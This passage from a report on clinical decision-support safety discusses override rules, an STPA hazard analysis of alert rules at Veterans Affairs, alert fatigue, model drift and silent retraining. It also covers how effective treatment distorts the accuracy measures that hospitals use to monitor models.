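- **The final say:** who chooses the action, who prevails if two advisers or two people give conflicting instructions, and what exceptions apply.
- **Silence:** what happens if nobody responds. If an action would follow automatically, the rule states how the organisation knows that the person saw the warning.
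- **Time:** how long a proper check takes, and what staff do when they have less time than that.
- **Options:** who may modify, override, verify, disable or escalate, and who takes over the work once the system is off.
- **Shared information:** how each person or system that can give an order learns what the others have ordered. The controller at Überlingen had no such information about TCAS.
- **Handover:** who has authority during a change of shift, and how the newcomer learns what the model has just recommended or changed.
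- **Records:** which acceptances and overrides need a reason, who reads the reasons, and a ban on using agreement rates as a target.
- **Responsibility:** what the user answers for, what the hospital and the developer answer for, and how the organisation protects someone who departs from the advice in good faith.
- **Measurement:** how often staff override wrong advice, how many decisions leave too little time to check, and what result would make the organisation withdraw the model.

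A one-page rule might be enough for the blood-thinning drug. The doctor sets the dose on a form that opens blank, with the recommendation beside it, and the pharmacy sends nothing until the doctor has entered a number. A doctor who doesn't have three minutes for the check passes it to the pharmacist on call. Either of them can switch off the recommendations for a patient, but only the head of the ward can switch them off for everyone. Every three months the hospital reviews 200 recommendations, half of which were accepted, and it suspends the model if doctors have accepted more than an agreed share of the wrong ones.

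## Who finds out that the advisory model is wrong

A hospital can suspend a model for giving bad advice only if somebody notices that it is bad. This requires a second control loop, in which the advisory model is the controlled process. The controller is whoever can retrain the model, change its threshold, switch it off or warn its users. Like the doctor, this controller needs feedback, here on the model's errors.

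### From an error to a warning

Kim (2025), in *Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, gives the example of an alert for patients who take a certain drug and are overdue for a laboratory test. The hospital's record system changes its internal code for the drug, and nobody updates the rule behind the alert. The path from that error to a warning has six steps:

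| Step | In this example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The code changes and the alert stops appearing | The team responsible believes another group has updated the rule |
| Detection | Someone notices that patients are missing the test | Nobody can see an alert that never appears |
| Report | That person tells the team | They don't know whom to tell, or have no time |
| Diagnosis | The team traces the fault to the new code | The logs from that week no longer exist |
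| Correction | The team adds the code and tests the rule | The change breaks another rule |
| Notice | Doctors learn which patients missed an alert, and order the tests | The team closes the case and tells nobody |

Detection is the hardest step here. Kim points out that a team that sees no alerts may assume the rule is working. A lack of alerts could mean that every patient has had the test, or that the rule has stopped working. A needless alert annoys a doctor immediately, so a team that relies on complaints will hear mostly about false alarms. The team may then make its alerts rarer without learning which cases the alerts already miss.

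Both types of fault occur in practice. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine malfunctions involving how a drug enters the body, some with false alerts and some with missing ones. Similar faults tend to recur in different organisations, according to *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, so a hospital could start by looking for faults that others have found.

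The last step is easy to forget because the software works again by then, but correcting the rule doesn't help the patients who went without a test while the alert was missing.

### The Veterans Affairs analysis

Thomas and colleagues carried out the most detailed hazard analysis of this second loop, an STPA at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. It covers decision support in one record system, Oracle Cerner Millennium, whose rules are written by hand and don't use machine learning. Many of the scenarios came from interviews with experts on the system. A companion report by Leveson, Thomas and colleagues, *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology (HIT)*, adds that the department's own specialists checked the findings for plausibility. The interviews and checks make the scenarios credible, but don't show how often they happen or how many patients they harm.

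In the control structure, a clinician who wants a new alert asks a clinical council, a group of clinicians from one specialty. If the council approves, the health IT team decides whether the rule is technically possible, writes it and maintains it. The software then applies the rule to patients' records and sends alerts to clinicians, who treat the patients. The vendor supplies the record system and about a third of the rules. Administrators, regulators and insurers also appear in the diagram, but Thomas and colleagues did not analyse their control actions.

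The losses they consider include burnout among staff and the cost of care as well as harm to patients. They pick out 13 unsafe control actions for discussion, and these seven bear most directly on unnoticed errors:

| Controller | Unsafe control action | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Health IT team | Does not fix a broken rule | Nobody has submitted a ticket about it |
| Health IT team | Pulls an audit report too late | The log goes back only 30 days |
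| Health IT team | Does not install the vendor's new version of a rule | The new version needs other packages, and the team can't adapt it to local sites |
| Clinical council | Does not request a new rule when guidelines change | Nobody tracks which rules depend on which guideline |
| Decision support software | Raises no alert when the servers are overloaded | It skips the check without warning anyone |
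| Clinician | Records a drug in a way that cannot trigger an alert | The clinician believes the software can read free text |
| Clinician | Gives a treatment that interacts badly with the patient's condition | The alert looked like many trivial ones |

Thomas and colleagues attribute the problems to seven systemic factors. The lack of a clinical owner for each rule was the one that came up consistently in their interviews. After release, nobody has the job of checking whether a rule still matches current guidelines, how often it is wrong, or whether it has side effects. Many groups assume that the health IT team does this. A few specialties, such as pharmacy, have "super users" who sometimes informally look after their own rules.

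The health IT team is unlikely to have the resources to take on the job. Three or four people manage about 4,000 rules. Even with four people, spending one hour a year on each rule would take more than half of their working time. The servers are also under strain, and more hospitals are due to join the system.

The team therefore finds out about a broken rule mainly when a clinician chooses to submit a ticket, often after the fault has affected someone's care.

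Better information exists, but much of the **feedback is unused, delayed or missing**. The system records how often each alert appears and how often clinicians override it, but nobody is responsible for studying the figures. The detailed logs disappear after 30 days. The vendor does not reliably announce new versions of its rules, and the department is several versions behind on some of them. The department carefully records why it approved each rule but does not link that record to the rule in use, so whoever repairs the rule later may not know what it was for.

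The department also shows **inadequate learning from past events**. Members of the health IT team said they had never received feedback from a root cause analysis, the formal investigation that follows a serious incident. Leveson and colleagues found nobody who could remember one identifying a flaw in decision support. Yet *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* shows that the department's investigators had found related software faults. In one case, a laboratory test had no cut-off for an abnormal result, so the clinician received no notification and missed it. The investigators' reports may not be reaching the people who maintain the rules.

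Because departments have different priorities, a change that fixes a problem in one can cause errors in another. For example, one rule automatically updates the weight used to calculate a patient's doses. Ward staff value this because doctors often forget to enter the weight. But cancer specialists need the weight to stay fixed during chemotherapy, and a routine visit to another clinic can trigger an update that makes the treatment plan inaccurate.

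The remaining factor is inadequate oversight. Thomas and colleagues found no effective hazard analysis by the vendor or the department, and apparently no government requirement for one. They recommend more use of STPA, a hazard analysis method they helped develop, but they did not test whether an earlier analysis would have prevented the faults they describe.

### Alert overload

Clinicians are the health IT team's main source of reports, so anything that stops them reading alerts also weakens the second loop. The department's systems have about 70 per cent more rules than their civilian counterparts. In one scenario, clinicians see so many alerts that they dismiss them by habit to finish their work. A warning about a dangerous drug interaction may look exactly like one of little clinical importance, and the clinician may never realise it was useful.

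In another scenario, the clinician reads the alert and doesn't believe it. Earlier updates have produced incorrect alerts, and clinicians often have to sign off a task that can't be done in order to reach the next screen. A clinician who has lost trust in the system may ignore a correct recommendation to order a test, which is a form of under-reliance.

These scenarios need different remedies. Making serious alerts look different should help a clinician who dismisses everything by habit, but it will do little for one who no longer trusts the alerts, because only a run of correct alerts can restore that trust.

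The override figures do not show which problem is more common. Clinicians override about 90 per cent of alerts, but that figure includes messages whose only button is "OK". Suppose the system counts 900 overrides among 1,000 alerts. If 600 of the alerts had only an "OK" button, clinicians rejected 300 of the other 400, or 75 per cent. If 800 did, they rejected 100 of the other 200, or 50 per cent.

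Leveson and colleagues suggest giving clinicians separate buttons to accept or reject a recommendation, and tracking the answers. This would make the count of rejections more accurate, though a clinician could still reject a recommendation without reading the alert. They also want the hospital to acknowledge each fault report and later tell the person who made it what came of it, because people who hear nothing back stop reporting.

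### What carries over to learned models

Most of these findings concern the organisation around the software, so they should apply to learned models too. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) supports this with interviews of 21 clinicians, informatics specialists, computer scientists and legal or policy experts. Most of those who worked with models could describe specific failures, nearly all of which were discovered by chance or through improvised checks. One computer scientist recalled a hospital laboratory system, not a learned model, that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

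The people interviewed also had trouble saying whose job it was to find a model's errors. A machine-learning researcher thought the job belonged neither to researchers nor to the hospital's overworked IT staff. Another participant described training junior engineers who then left for better-paid jobs, taking their knowledge of the models with them. The sample was small and included people found through personal contacts, so the study cannot show how common these problems are.

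Learned models also need some safeguards that the Veterans Affairs analysis does not cover:

| Finding about hand-written rules | What a learned model adds |
|---|---|
| A rule can break when a code or guideline changes | Accuracy can also decline gradually, with no single event to prompt a check |
| Detailed logs disappear after 30 days | The log has to last until the outcome is known, and must include the inputs, the score and the model version |
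| Nobody can easily find the reason for a rule | There may be no written reason for a prediction, so the owner needs the training data, the target and the test results |
| The hospital falls behind the vendor's versions | A vendor may retrain a model it hosts without telling the hospital |
| One user can recognise and report a broken rule | Errors may fall on a small group of patients, so that each user sees only one or two |

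A model's gradual decline, or drift, is hard to see in its average accuracy. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of clinical AI after development. In one, by Kore and colleagues, the data changed in clinically meaningful ways without an obvious fall in overall performance. Other studies linked errors to the make of scanner or to changes in laboratory tests. A hospital can track these separately, along with calibration.

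Silent retraining causes a different problem, because the model's errors change while its display looks the same. Suppose doctors have learned that a model exaggerates the risk for patients with kidney disease. If the vendor corrects this without telling them, they will go on discounting warnings that are now accurate. The hospital's test results will also apply to a version no longer in use. To prevent this, the hospital can require the vendor to give notice of every new version. It can then run the new version alongside the old one on stored cases and tell users what has changed.

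Some researchers have tested models that retrain when a monitor detects drift. The monitor then controls the model, so an analyst should ask when retraining would be unsafe. Retraining can be unsafe when the new training data come from patients whom doctors treated because of the model's alerts.

### When good treatment makes the model look wrong

Suppose a ward has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would deteriorate without early treatment. A model flags 150 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors treat everyone it flags and nobody else, and the treatment prevents three quarters of the deteriorations it could prevent. Of the 80 flagged patients who would have deteriorated, 60 therefore stay well and 20 do not:

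| | Without treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 150 | 20 of 150 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 850 | 20 of 850 |
| Positive predictive value | 53% | 13% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |

The records make a useful model look poor, and more so the better the treatment works. If the treatment had no effect, the records would show the true 53 per cent.

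Retraining the model on these records will teach it that patients like those it flagged have a 13 per cent risk. If the threshold for an alert is 30 per cent, such patients may no longer trigger one. Doctors who wait for an alert would then leave them untreated, including those like the 60 whom treatment had saved. El Arab and colleagues describe a study that found the same effect, in which successful models appeared to get worse. Monitoring that accounted for this effect could avoid harmful retraining.

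Bad advice can also be hard to detect from the records. In this example, 130 flagged patients received treatment and stayed well. The treatment saved 60 of them, and the other 70 never needed it. The two groups' records may look the same, so the hospital can't tell from the outcomes how many people it treated needlessly. Recommended doses have the same problem, because a doctor who follows the advice never sees what another dose would have done.

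Overridden alerts provide some comparison cases, but they are not a fair sample. Doctors probably override alerts most often for patients they have good reason to think are well, and those patients would tend to do better regardless of the model's output.

The hospital could get a fair comparison by withholding a random tenth of the alerts. In the example, this would affect 15 patients, of whom about eight would deteriorate without treatment, compared with two if doctors had received the alerts. Harm to six more patients would be hard to justify unless there was real doubt that the alerts helped.

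A silent test before release avoids this harm because it takes nothing away from existing care. For a model already in use, specialists can do a blind review of both flagged and unflagged patients, like the one suggested for overrides. They can judge whether each alert was reasonable given what staff knew at the time, even if treatment has changed the outcome. Specialists can also make mistakes, so their review is an imperfect measure of the model's accuracy.

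### Does monitoring catch errors in time?

Thomas and colleagues make five recommendations. Learned models need the same things, though reports from 2025 and 2026 suggest that hospitals provide them unevenly. The first row below draws on Owens and colleagues, and the others on the studies reviewed by El Arab and colleagues:

| Veterans Affairs recommendation | What researchers report about clinical AI |
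|---|---|
| Give rules a formal owner whose role survives reorganisations | No existing role seems a natural fit; one interviewee suggested copying hospital laboratories, which must have a named director |
| Look for problems before users report them | Some teams track drift, technical failures and user feedback |
| Coordinate updates with the vendor | One programme compared software versions and watched for errors after updates |
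| Provide enough staff | The capacity to monitor models differs widely between hospitals |
| Use incident investigations to improve the rules | The programme that compared versions also investigated the causes of errors |

Radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* generally thought that the vendor and the healthcare provider should share responsibility for monitoring, though several said the provider should bear most of it. Leveson and colleagues want a single person in charge of safety across the whole organisation, and argue that a hospital cannot delegate safety to a vendor whose basic goal is profit. The two positions are compatible if the vendor has to supply logs and report version changes and known faults, while one person at the hospital decides whether the model stays in use.

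Few hospitals seem to have reached that point. Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic centres. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare* also concludes that governance with defined responsibilities, escalation routes and corrective measures is not widely established.

There is little evidence that monitoring catches faults before they affect patients. For hand-written rules, Thomas and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 93 per cent of chief medical information officers reported at least one malfunction in the previous year. Faults were discovered much more often in live patient care than in routine testing (83 per cent against 31 per cent, with some overlap between the categories). *WHERE DOES RESPONSIBILITY LIE?* quotes the survey's conclusion that existing testing, monitoring and feedback were inadequate to detect malfunctions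 before they reached users.

In El Arab and colleagues' review, the clearest example of finding a learned model's faults early is a silent trial by Kwong and colleagues. Before any clinician used their model, they found that it performed markedly worse on new patients than it had in development. Monitoring of models in live use has also found faults, including images sent to the wrong place and false alarms associated with a particular make of scanner, but only after the models were part of patients' care. El Arab and colleagues found few direct studies of live monitoring, most of them in wealthy countries and many in radiology. Almost no trials compare ways of monitoring, so nobody has yet shown that hospitals with better monitoring harm fewer patients.

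A hospital can catch some faults early without waiting for better evidence. For Kim's drug alert, a program could use the current drug codes each morning to create an invented patient who has taken the drug for a year without the required test. If no alert appears, the team knows that day that the rule is broken. A set of invented patients could also test a learned model, though they would reveal a broken input more reliably than a poor judgment about an unusual case. In one of the Veterans Affairs scenarios, clinicians have invented patients for testing, but every update of the record system deletes them, just when they would be most useful.
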